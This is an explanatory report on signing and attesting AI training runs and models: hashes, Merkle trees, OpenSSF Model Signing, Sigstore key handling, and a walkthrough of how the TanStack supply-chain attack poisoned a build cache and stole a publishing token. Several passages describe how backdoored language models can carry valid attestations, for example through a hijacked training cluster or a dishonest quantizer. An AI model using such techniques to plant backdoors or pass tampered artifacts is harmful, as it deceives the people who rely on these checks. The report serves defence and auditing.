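# Audit Certificates for AI Training Pipelines: Signing, Access Control, and Threats of Tampering and Replay

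## What an audit certificate for a training run contains

An audit certificate for a training run is a signed record of what went into training an AI model, how the run proceeded and what model came out. It lets people who were not present, such as outside auditors or customers who have downloaded the model, check later whether their files match those in the record. Software companies have long issued similar records for ordinary programs. They use the term "provenance" for the record of where an artifact came from and how it was made, and "attestation" for a signed claim about an artifact, a process or a machine. The practice is newer and less settled for trained models.

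Audit certificates are in demand because developers now build models largely from other people's components. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) found in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a reference stack of 48 open-source projects pulls in 11,508 packages. They also note that in February 2024 researchers reported roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main distribution site for open models, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A certificate helps people detect that a file has changed since it was signed, but it does not prevent changes or show that whoever filled in the record told the truth.

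### An example: run R-17

Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their bills. Its engineers download a base model, a general-purpose model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, and fine-tune it, which means that they train it further on a small dataset of their own. The dataset has four files: tariffs, outages, billing, and a file of requests that the chatbot should turn down. The training code sits in a version-control repository, where each saved state of the code is a commit. The code runs inside a container image, a packaged copy of the libraries it needs. The run takes 1,200 steps. Call it R-17. Its certificate might look like this, with invented digests cut to eight characters:

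- Run identifier: R-17
- Start and end: 12 November 2026, 08:00 to 19:40 UTC
- Signer: the supplier's training platform, key TP-3, algorithm ML-DSA-65
- Base model: digest 5e0b71c4
- Dataset: four files, Merkle root a93d0f26
- Code: commit 41c7e9d2, source archive with digest c80a5b13
- Container image: digest 07f4d6ea
- Settings: digest d25c98b0 of a file with the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds
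- Hardware: accelerator type and driver version
- Event log: four entries, last chain value 6b1e34f9
- Output model: digest f87a20cd
- Signature: computed over all the fields above

Most of these fields follow a proposal in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), which lists six groups of claims that a trainer can bind to a run and its output: the data, the code, the software environment, the training settings, the hardware, and run metadata such as start and end times. The paper also proposes recording the sampling policy (how the run drew examples from the dataset). In R-17, the sampling policy belongs in the settings file.

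Existing systems divide the record differently. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that issues two linked files: an inventory of the model's ingredients (an "AI bill of materials") and a record of the training step in the in-toto attestation format. A verifier checks the signature on the inventory, then checks the record that the inventory refers to. The link between the files, which relies on digests, matters more than how the record is divided.

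### Digests

A digest, or hash, is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is one word or a model of many gigabytes. A small change to the input gives an unrelated digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

There are more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. A digest can identify a file only if nobody can find such a pair. For R-17, an outsider could look for a second billing file with the same digest as the existing one, which for SHA-256 would take about 2^256 attempts. The supplier could also prepare two files together, a harmless one to show the auditor and another to train on, and adjust both until their digests match. This is easier because either file can change,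 but it still takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. Cryptographers call a function that withstands the second attack collision-resistant.

An audit needs collision resistance because the trainer may be the one who cheats. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a system for certifying training runs, assumes a malicious trainer who controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage but cannot find collisions. This assumption rules out some older hash functions, such as SHA-1, for which researchers produced a collision in 2017. Many code repositories name their commits by SHA-1 digests, so R-17's certificate also has a SHA-256 digest of the source archive.

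*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a training log in which each record ends with a CRC32, a 32-bit checksum, while a SHA-256 hash identifies the log file as a whole. The checksum catches accidental corruption, such as from a failing disk, but it does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone can alter a record and compute a new checksum to match.

A digest does not reliably hide its input. Tan and colleagues propose storing the training settings as a digest, but if only a few thousand combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings are plausible, a reader can hash them all and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to mix in a secret random value before hashing, which produces what cryptographers call a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes audits in which the provider sends the auditor commitments to the model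 and the training data without revealing either.

### Why a digest needs a signature

Suppose the supplier puts R-17's output model on a download server, with its digest in a text file next to it. The text file is no better protected than the model, so an attacker who breaks into the server can replace the model, compute the digest of the replacement and overwrite the text file. Every customer who then checks the model against the digest will find that they match.

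A digital signature prevents an attacker from producing a matching value. The signer generates a private key, which stays secret, and a public key for everyone else. A signing program takes the private key and a message and returns a signature. A checking program takes the public key, the message and the signature, and accepts or rejects. In a sound scheme, nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many genuine signatures. The training platform signs the text of R-17's certificate, which is about a page long. Because that text contains the digests, the one signature covers the model, the dataset and everything else.

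The signature covers exact bytes, so signer and verifier must write the fields in the same way. Two certificates with the same contents but a different field order have different digests. The same issue arises in the zero-knowledge audits of *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), where a developer proves a statement about a model without disclosing the model.

The framework writes out the compiled program, its calibration data and the model's weights in a fixed order, then computes one digest over the whole bundle. Any change to the bundle, even a recompilation, invalidates all earlier proofs.

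To rely on a signature, the auditor has to know that key TP-3 belongs to the supplier's training platform. If the key came from the same download server, the attacker could have replaced it too. But the auditor needs to obtain the key only once, by a route the attacker does not control, and can then check every certificate the platform issues. In *AIBoMGen*, the platform signs everything with a single key pair that it manages, and verifiers receive the public key. Services such as Sigstore instead tie signatures to an account or an organisation.

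### The choice of signature algorithm

The choice of algorithm became more pressing in December 2026. The NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, urged everyone responsible for classified and military networks, including suppliers, to switch sooner to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. AI companies had told the government of weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

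Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, concludes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than people thought. He infers this from the list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for. The affected curves would include P-256 and Ed25519, two common choices for signatures. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack. In the news report *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) point out that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that the agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat".

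ML-DSA, NIST's general-purpose post-quantum signature standard, is the better choice under both readings, so a trainer choosing an algorithm now does not have to decide between them. R-17 uses ML-DSA. Where it is not yet available, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384 as a stopgap.

Certificates are more exposed here than most signed messages because they must remain credible years later. Anyone who learns to compute a private key from its public key can sign a new certificate with any date on it, and no one can detect the forgery from the signature alone. Adding a stronger signature is not enough if verifiers still accept the weak one alone. Valsorda makes the general point that authentication is secure only once the verifier trusts no vulnerable keys. The list he quotes contains no hash functions, so this dispute does not affect the structures below, which need only a hash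 function.

### Hash chains

R-17's event log has four entries: the platform loaded the inputs, saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through) at step 600, finished step 1,200, and wrote the output model. A hash chain ties each entry to everything before it. With H for the hash function and || for joining two strings end to end, the rule is

h_t = H(h_(t-1) || entry_t)

where h_0 is a fixed starting value. So h_1 depends on the first entry, h_2 on h_1 and the second entry, and h_4 on all four. If someone edits the checkpoint entry, h_2 changes, and so do h_3 and h_4. If someone swaps two entries or removes one from the middle, the last value changes as well. An auditor who holds the log recomputes the chain and compares the result with the last chain value in the certificate.

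The comparison needs a trustworthy copy of that last value. Anyone who can write to the whole log can edit an entry and recompute all the later values, leaving the log internally consistent. The signature on R-17's certificate covers h_4 to guard against this.

Liu and Sharma build a signed chain with an entry for every update of a model's weights. Each entry contains a digest of the data batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state (the quantities that the training algorithm carries from step to step), taken before and after the update. The fingerprints after one update must match those before the next. A plain event log can't be checked this way. R-17's four entries could all be intact even if the platform did something unrecorded between steps 600 and 1,200.

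### Merkle trees

A chain suits events that happen in order. For a set of files, where an auditor may want to check one without fetching the rest, a Merkle tree is more convenient. Take R-17's four dataset files, F1 (tariffs), F2 (outages), F3 (billing) and F4 (refusals). The platform first hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs:

- L1 = H(F1), L2 = H(F2), L3 = H(F3), L4 = H(F4)
- N12 = H(L1 || L2), N34 = H(L3 || L4)
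- root = H(N12 || N34)

Only the root goes into the certificate. (Practical designs put a different prefix before files and before pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a file.)

An auditor wants to confirm that a billing file, F3, belongs to the certified dataset. The supplier provides F3 and two digests, L4 and N12, which form an inclusion proof. The auditor computes L3 from F3, then N34 from L3 and L4, then the root from N12 and N34, and compares the root with a93d0f26 in the certificate. The auditor never sees the other three files. Each doubling of the number of files adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for about a million files has 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

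*Show Me You Comply* uses a Merkle tree to restrict which inputs an audit may run on. The Merkle root of the approved inputs is public, and the developer must supply an inclusion proof for each audited execution. For R-17, an inclusion proof establishes that the billing file is under the root, but not whether the training program read it or also read a fifth file that nobody listed.

Other systems divide the data differently. *Sentry* (2025) signs and checks models and datasets on the graphics processor. Its coarsest option for models is one digest for the whole model. For datasets, it keeps a running sum of digests for each data source as batches load. The sum is the same in any order, which helps when the loader shuffles the data, but the final digest therefore identifies the examples without recording their order. In R-17, the order has to come from the settings file, which contains the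 random seeds that determine the shuffling.

### What happens when one file changes

Suppose someone edits F3 after the run, perhaps to remove customer complaints that would embarrass the supplier. This changes L3, and therefore N34 and the root. L1, L2, L4 and N12 stay the same, and so does the digest of the output model, since nobody has retrained it. The certificate's signature is still valid because the certificate hasn't changed, but the recomputed root no longer matches the recorded one. If the supplier also kept the list of L1 to L4, the auditor can see that F3, the billing file, changed.

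A more determined attacker goes on to alter the certificate, and then a different check has to catch the change.

| What the attacker does | What fails |
|---|---|
| Edits F3 after the run | Recomputed dataset root against the recorded root |
| Also writes the new root into the certificate | The signature |
| Also signs the altered certificate with a new key | The signer's key against the key the auditor expects |
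| Signs it with the platform's stolen key instead | Nothing in the certificate; only an earlier copy held elsewhere gives it away |
| Edits F3 before the run starts | Nothing; the certificate correctly describes the edited file |

An attacker who has stolen the key also has to rewrite the event log, whose first entry contains the dataset root, and recompute all four chain values. That takes a fraction of a second. An edit made before the run is detectable only if a record of the data exists from before the edit. *Sentry* has each data provider sign a digest of its dataset, which would give R-17's auditor an earlier record to compare against.

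### Five questions about a certificate

People who call a certificate "valid" may mean several things, and it helps to ask about them separately:

- Is the record unaltered?
- Who signed it?
- Is it current?
- Is it true?
- Was the run acceptable?

Digests and signatures show whether the record has been altered and which key signed it, but not whether it is current. Suppose that in December the supplier finds outdated prices in the billing file, trains a replacement model and withdraws R-17. The old model still matches its certificate, and the signature is still valid. To detect the withdrawal, a verifier needs information from outside the certificate, such as an up-to-date list of withdrawn runs. If the verifier can query the signer, it can also send a nonce, a value used only once, which the signer must include in the answer so that the verifier can reject old answers.

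It is harder to verify that the record is true. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but gives no information about the process that produced it. They describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model that has a valid chain of attestations but contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. An independent party can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source and comparing digests, but two runs of the same training procedure generally give different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. In their account, attestation moves trust from the artifact to whoever attests. An auditor who accepts R-17's certificate is therefore trusting the training platform.

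Even a true and current record may describe a run that nobody should have approved. The engineers may have listed every file correctly but trained on data they had no right to use, or the chatbot may give dangerous advice. Checking the record cannot show whether the run should have been approved, because that depends on standards outside the record. Tan and colleagues note that integrity checks cannot rule out backdoors. They propose a policy gate, which admits or refuses a model according to rules, with further scrutiny for risky cases.

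A test result attached to the certificate gives limited assurance about how the model will perform on new data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* examines audits in which the provider proves, without revealing the model, that it reaches a certain accuracy on an audit dataset. If the provider sees that dataset before committing to a model, it can choose one that does well there and badly on fresh data. The proof is still sound and the certified accuracy is correct for that dataset, but it doesn't show a chatbot buyer how well the model will answer customers' future questions.

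### Replay attacks and re-execution

The word "replay" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In a security replay attack, someone presents a genuine certificate again when or where it should not count. In research on training audits, "replay" often means running recorded training steps again to check them, which is better called re-execution.

R-17's certificate includes the digest of the output model, so a verifier who recomputes that digest will detect a replay attack that uses the certificate with a different model. An attacker could still replay the certificate with the same model in the wrong circumstances, for example after the model has been withdrawn, or in live service when the supplier had approved it only for testing.

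Rerunning parts of the training helps check whether the record is true. In Liu and Sharma's "replay challenges", the system picks recorded updates at random, reruns them and checks that the results match the record. Abdullah X reruns long stretches of training and gets identical results. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, all 2,775,208,960 stored numbers matched, as did the optimizer's state. This is an exception to the claim that training cannot be reproduced, but only with a single graphics processor and a fixed software environment. Abdullah X does not claim the same across different hardware.

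The result also affects what R-17's supplier has to keep. Abdullah X records the order of the examples, the random seed and learning rate for each small batch, and the points at which the optimizer updates the weights. The fixed part of this log takes 32 bytes per small batch. If each of R-17's 1,200 steps used eight such batches, the fixed part would total about 307 kilobytes, plus the list of example identifiers. The supplier has to store the log itself, along with the data and a starting checkpoint, because a digest in the certificate can confirm that a copy of the log is genuine but can't be used to recover it. The supplier also has to decide to do this before the run begins, since exact re-execution is generally impossible if the trainer did not record these details at the time.

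## Signing a finished model: the OpenSSF Model Signing format

R-17's certificate identifies the output model by a single digest, f87a20cd, but a model is usually stored as a folder containing one or more weight files, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format from the Open Source Security Foundation for putting one signature on such a folder. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the work. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first stable version of the software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*.

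### From a folder to a signature file

Suppose R-17's folder has four files: two weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer. The signing program hashes each file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest. The program can also compute a root digest over the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by one value, which is f87a20cd for R-17.

The program then writes the manifest into a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for claims about software. Each statement identifies artifacts by digest and includes a predicate, which contains the claim. Because this form is fixed, the same software can read a statement about a model's files and a statement about how someone built a program.

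Next, the program signs the statement and puts statement and signature together in an envelope called DSSE, for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. The envelope holds the statement as an encoded block of bytes. Because the signature covers those bytes, a verifier does not have to work out in which order the signer wrote the fields. Finally, the program adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key, and saves everything as one file in the Sigstore bundle format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) walks through these layers, which for R-17 would look like this (again with invented digests):

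- Bundle, saved as model.sig
  - Verification material: a public key, or an identity certificate with a log entry
  - DSSE envelope
    - in-toto statement
      - Weights, part 1: 93ab07de
      - Weights, part 2: 1c64f05b
      - Configuration: e2780a91
      - Tokenizer: 40bd6c3f
      - Root digest: f87a20cd
    - Signature over the statement

The signature is stored in a separate file next to the model, so the model's own files don't change. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that putting the signature inside the model would require changes to every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing.

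### Verification

The verifier needs the folder, the signature file and the name or key of the signer it expects. CoSAI recommends that it first decide whether this signer is acceptable and then check the signature. If both checks pass, the program takes the list of digests from the statement, hashes the files on the verifier's own disk and confirms that every entry in the two lists matches. When Red Hat tried this on a small Granite model from IBM, the untouched model passed. After the tester deleted the configuration file, the same command failed, although the weights were intact.

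A file that is in the folder but not in the manifest is harder to handle. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the software added an option to ignore such files, which is convenient for logs and notes. But Google warns that attackers can exploit some model formats to run code when a program loads the file, so an unsigned file could defeat the whole check if the loader picks it up.

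The verifying software can also have bugs. In version 1.0, the command-line tool could report success and return the exit code for success after a failed verification. An automated pipeline that checked only the exit code would have let an altered model through. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

CoSAI advises verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that if the main processor hashes the model and then copies it to a graphics processor, an attacker could still alter the data between the check and the use.

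### Four ways to hold the signing key

Under OMS, the signer chooses which key to use. The options differ mainly in what an attacker would have to steal and how long the attacker could use it.

| Key option | What must stay secret | What a thief could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key pair | The private key | Any model, until verifiers stop accepting the public key |
| Certificate from the organisation's own authority | The signing key and the authority's key | With the signing key, any model in that signer's name; with the authority's key, any model in any name under that authority |
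| Key in a hardware device | The device's PIN and access to the computer that uses it | Any model, for as long as the access lasts |
| Sigstore | The login, and a one-time key for a few minutes | Any model in that login's name, for as long as the login works |

A long-lived key pair is the simplest option. The supplier keeps the private key in a file, but anyone who copies that file can sign models on their own computer, and the supplier may never find out. After a theft, the supplier has to contact every verifier and persuade them to stop trusting the old key.

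An organisation with its own certificate authority can replace signing keys without contacting verifiers. The authority issues identity certificates (distinct from audit certificates), which are short signed documents confirming that a public key belongs to a certain name. Verifiers hold only the authority's certificate and accept any signing key that the authority has certified. The authority's key is more dangerous to lose than a signing key, but the organisation needs it only to issue certificates and can keep it offline. OMS also permits self-signed certificates, but these have no authority behind them and protect no better than a bare key.

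A hardware device, such as a smart card or a hardware security module, signs on request and is designed never to release the private key. An intruder on the connected computer can have the device sign a malicious model but cannot extract the key. Any signatures the intruder obtains remain valid after the intrusion ends. The software's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), describes an option to store the device's PIN in a file, and an intruder who can read that file needs nothing else to have the device sign.

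Version 1.1.1 accepts hardware keys only on the curves P-256, P-384 and P-521, and the documentation's example for ordinary keys uses P-256. Since Valsorda's analysis casts doubt on P-256, a supplier that signs with this version would do better to use P-384 and keep the ML-DSA signature on the audit certificate.

#### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived key, and the developers of OMS recommend it as the default. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how it works during training. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated job identifies itself through the platform it runs on. The login provider issues a token. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues an identity certificate that links the login to a new key. The program signs the model, discards the private key, and records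 the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public transparency log.

Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that the certificate lasts roughly ten minutes, so nearly everyone who verifies the model will do so after it has expired. The bundle therefore includes either a signed timestamp or the log entry as evidence that the signature was made within those ten minutes. An inclusion proof, like the one that placed the billing file under R-17's dataset root, shows that the entry is in the log.

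An attacker who takes over a signer's login can still sign. In the TanStack attack of May 2026, malicious software carried valid certificates. Sigstore adds a public record of each signature, which helps only if the login's real owner looks for entries they did not make. Google writes that the log also rules out split views, in which different users receive different models, but this holds only if readers can tell that they all see the same log. A company can run a private Sigstore instance, but outsiders may then be unable to watch for suspicious entries.

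In November 2026, Chainguard, a software security company, found a flaw in how Sigstore's key and timestamp checks worked together. The flaw broke the ten-minute limit by letting anyone with one stolen login token keep producing valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it. The OMS software relies on Sigstore's Python library, one of the libraries fixed, so anyone who verifies models this way should update the library.

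### Why the verifier has to name the signer

An attacker could download R-17's model, alter the weights, log in to Sigstore with an ordinary Google account and sign the result. The signature would be valid, the certificate would be genuine, the log entry would exist and every file would match the manifest. A verifier who checks only that the signature is valid would accept the altered model.

For this reason, the verification command for Sigstore requires both an identity and a login provider. The provider matters because two providers could each vouch for the same email address. The software has defaults for hashing and signing but none for verification, since only the verifier can decide whom to trust. For an automated job on GitHub, the identity includes the repository, workflow file and branch, so R-17's customers could require a signature from the supplier's release workflow and reject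 one from an employee's personal account.

The verifier should get the expected identity or key by a different route from the model, as with key TP-3. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users of the company's NGC catalogue to download the model, then the signature, then NVIDIA's public certificate. All three come from NGC, so if an attacker replaced them all, only a customer who had saved the certificate earlier would notice.

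When a hub signs on behalf of its users, what the signature means depends on the hub's access control. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, in which the hub signs each model during upload in the name of the uploader's account. Access rules determine who may sign for an organisation. Signing this way makes it harder to pass off a model from a lookalike account as Meta's, but someone who takes over a real Meta account on the hub would get a valid Meta signature.

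### Large files, many files and many checkpoints

Hashing a large model takes noticeable time. *Sentry* reports that GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes 34 seconds to save and up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. If each parameter takes four bytes, the model is about 6.4 gigabytes. At the slowest of these hashing speeds, a 100-gigabyte model would take nearly seven minutes. Spoczynski and Melara likewise put a SHA-256 check of a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes.

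Graphics processors can do this much faster. *Sentry*'s fastest tree-hashing design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor in most settings. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, for which ordinary processors have special instructions. A supplier that chooses SHA-256 therefore has less to gain from moving the work to a graphics processor than the factor of 269 suggests.

OMS can reduce the waiting time by hashing files in parallel and splitting large files into shards, one gigabyte each by default, with a digest for each shard. According to Red Hat, Hugging Face recommends weight files of around 20 gigabytes, so each file would have about 20 digests. A customer who needs only one of several formats in the same folder can check only the files for that format.

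If the supplier signed every file separately, an attacker could combine files from different releases. For example, the supplier might correct R-17's configuration file because the old one let the chatbot skip a safety filter. The old file would still have a valid signature, so an attacker could put it back next to the current weights. With a single signature over the whole manifest, that combination fails verification.

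CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, which lets customers detect later changes but doesn't protect against changes made in the days before signing.

A long run may save many checkpoints, and each one that an auditor might later examine needs its own digests. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that checking dozens of model variants a day can take hours of processor time. They also criticize current methods for measuring the entire model again after a small update. *Sentry* can record a digest for each layer, so an auditor can confirm that fine-tuning changed only the intended layers. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS software computes digests only for files and shards, which may cut across layers.

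### Conversion and quantization after signing

R-17's supplier may want to run the chatbot on cheaper hardware, commonly by quantizing the model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen. Quantization produces a new file with an unrelated digest, so the original signature no longer covers the model the supplier runs. Converting a model to another file format has the same effect. CoSAI recommends signing the model again after every such change.

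But a new signature alone does not connect the quantized file to the original. A third party often does the quantizing, and Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest third party can insert a backdoor and still sign the result validly. To confirm that the quantized model comes from the signed original, a verifier has to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes.

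Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running quantized models on one's own computer. Of the 198 that contained a model file, none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to produce it, so none met their standard for independent checking. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148. The standard partly explains the result, because it requires settings that GGUF has no field for. A verifier can also guess these settings, which worked in at least three cases.

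The settings matter because of rounding. The quantizer divides the weights into blocks and searches for the scale that loses the least precision in each block. Some processors multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. When two scales are almost equally good, this small rounding difference can change which one the quantizer selects, and therefore the bytes it produces. One compiler setting removed the difference between the machines that Liu and Tsai tested. It had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the setting and 10.744 without it.

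They then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories. Using only the model cards (the descriptions publishers post with their models), they reproduced one. Once they also had the right arithmetic setting and the exact precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model, they matched seven of the eight on a standard PC processor. Publishing these missing details would take little effort.

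Quantizers often use calibration statistics, collected by running the model on sample text, to decide which weights need the most precision. Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics for one model from the same text, but none of the 186 entries exactly matched the originals, and quantizing with the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tables. The publisher therefore has to keep the original statistics and record their digest.

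Accepting a near match would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among ordinary rounding differences, and the statistical check missed a targeted edit. They therefore propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of all inputs, including the source weights' digest and the settings, so that others can repeat the step exactly. This would not help against a source model designed to turn harmful when quantized, because repeating the step would reproduce the harm. R-17's supplier could treat quantization as a further run, with its own certificate that lists f87a20cd as an input.

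### Adoption

NVIDIA is the clearest case of routine use. It has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, a month before version 1.0 came out. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format as a standard in June. OpenSSF's July case study lists Kaggle among the hubs with OMS but describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype. The software reached version 1.1.1 in October 2025 and was still labelled alpha.

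At the end of 2026, OMS looks like a usable standard with one large, well-documented adopter. In October, Liu and Tsai still cited NVIDIA's catalogue and the Sigstore project as their examples of model signing. It is unclear how many models on the open hubs have OMS signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three registries for ordinary software, but it predates OMS. A new count of the same kind would show how many do. For ordinary open-source software, Chainguard already calls Sigstore the standard way to sign without long-lived keys.

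CoSAI's paper, which its governing board approved in September 2025, sets out three stages for organisations that want to go beyond a basic signature. In the first, which is the stage OMS currently delivers, the producer signs the model as a sealed object. In the second, signatures link a model to the models and other components it came from. In the third, the producer also signs structured claims about how it made the model and how the model performs, and customers' systems automatically check those claims against their own rules.

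### What the signature leaves open

An OMS signature on R-17 covers the four files in the output folder. If someone altered the billing data before training, or if the platform ran code other than what was in the repository, the signature on the resulting model would still be valid. Google states explicitly that signing protects users of a model provided that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and nobody has compromised it.

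The format's in-toto statement can take extra fields, and Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources, hardware and compliance information among the planned additions. Such claims can also go in separate statements. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the project's site, ralphbean distinguishes the model signature from a record of how the developer built the model and from an inventory of its datasets and other components. All three can be in-toto statements in Sigstore bundles, and in a companion proposal ralphbean proposes that each refer to the model by its root digest.

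The supplier could publish R-17's audit certificate as a second statement about f87a20cd. The training platform would sign this statement, and its predicate would contain the dataset root, code, settings and event log. A customer who receives only model.sig can check who signed the chatbot's files and whether they have changed since, but has no signed evidence of which data the supplier used to train the chatbot.

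## Valid certificates on malicious software: the TanStack attack of May 2026

Customers who accept R-17's audit certificate trust that the training platform ran only the recorded code. Users of ordinary software trust build platforms in the same way. On 11 May 2026, an attacker hijacked the release process of the software project TanStack and published malware with valid certificates.

TanStack makes open-source libraries for building websites, which developers download from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each, in six minutes. Kurmi (2026), whose company StepSecurity detected the attack, reported that the affected packages together have millions of downloads a week.

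The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected version. According to the official advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), it collected keys and passwords for cloud services, GitHub and remote servers. It then looked up which other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of those. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an analysis by the maintainers of a security framework for software releases, reports that the malware spread to more than 170 packages. Some were in the npm namespace of Mistral, a French AI company. Grafana Labs, one of the victims, concludes in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion stayed within the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

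### How the attacker got in

TanStack builds and releases its packages with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs, called workflows, on GitHub's computers. TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley published on the day of the attack, identifies three weaknesses and concludes that the attacker needed all of them.

One weakness let strangers run code inside the project. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and a TanStack workflow automatically built each proposal to measure its effect on package size. GitHub normally asks a maintainer to approve a newcomer's first job, but this workflow used a trigger that skips that step and runs the job in the project's own security context. Another TanStack workflow used a safer trigger and waited for approval, which nobody gave.

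The attacker's job and the release job also shared a cache, which stores downloaded components so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. The workflow's author had tried to contain the risk by giving the attacker's job read-only permissions, but those permissions don't restrict writing to the cache. The attacker's code left altered components where the release job would look for them. Two minutes after the job saved the cache, the attacker removed all changes from the proposal and closed it, but the altered components stayed in the cache.

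Finally, code running in the release job could use the project's publishing identity. The release job obtains a short-lived token that proves to npm which workflow the job belongs to, so TanStack doesn't store an npm password. When the job loaded the altered components, the malware in them copied this token from the computer's memory and used it to publish packages directly.

The altered cache lay unused for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 UTC, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow, and accepted another a minute later. The malware published one set of package versions to npm at 19:20 and a second at 19:26, before the workflow runs ended. It also broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and both runs ended as failures.

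None of these techniques was new. TanStack traces the cache technique to research from 2024 and the theft of the token to an attack in March 2025. Two weeks before the TanStack attack, *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) listed features of the service that recur in such incidents, including the same trigger and a cache that "crosses trust boundaries silently".

### What the certificates contained

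Each malicious package had a provenance certificate, signed through Sigstore, that correctly named the builder (a computer hosted by GitHub), the repository (TanStack's own) and the workflow (the release workflow on the main branch). SLSA describes the certificates as indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

A customer who checked for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have accepted the malware, because it ran inside that workflow. The check is still worth making, because it stops an attacker who uploads an impostor package under a similar name. That attacker cannot get a certificate naming TanStack's repository.

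By the five questions about R-17's certificate, these certificates were unaltered, current and true, and the expected identity had signed them, but the run itself was the problem. The certificates identified the workflow but not the step that had produced the package, and the workflow's publishing step had never run. TanStack lists a check for releases from unexpected steps as a possible remedy.

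The certificate also links a package to its source code, so developers can inspect the code and decide whether to trust it. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that this link does not guarantee that the package is free of malicious code. Anyone who followed the link from a malicious TanStack package would have found the project's genuine code, because the attacker never changed the main branch. To see the problem, they would have had to compare the package with the source and notice an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes.

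### SLSA's build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for describing how well a build process resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Build level | What it requires | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was made | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
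| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

A Level 1 record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. Forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though according to the specification that attack may be easy. Level 3 is meant to stop most adversaries from forging records, and it adds two main requirements.

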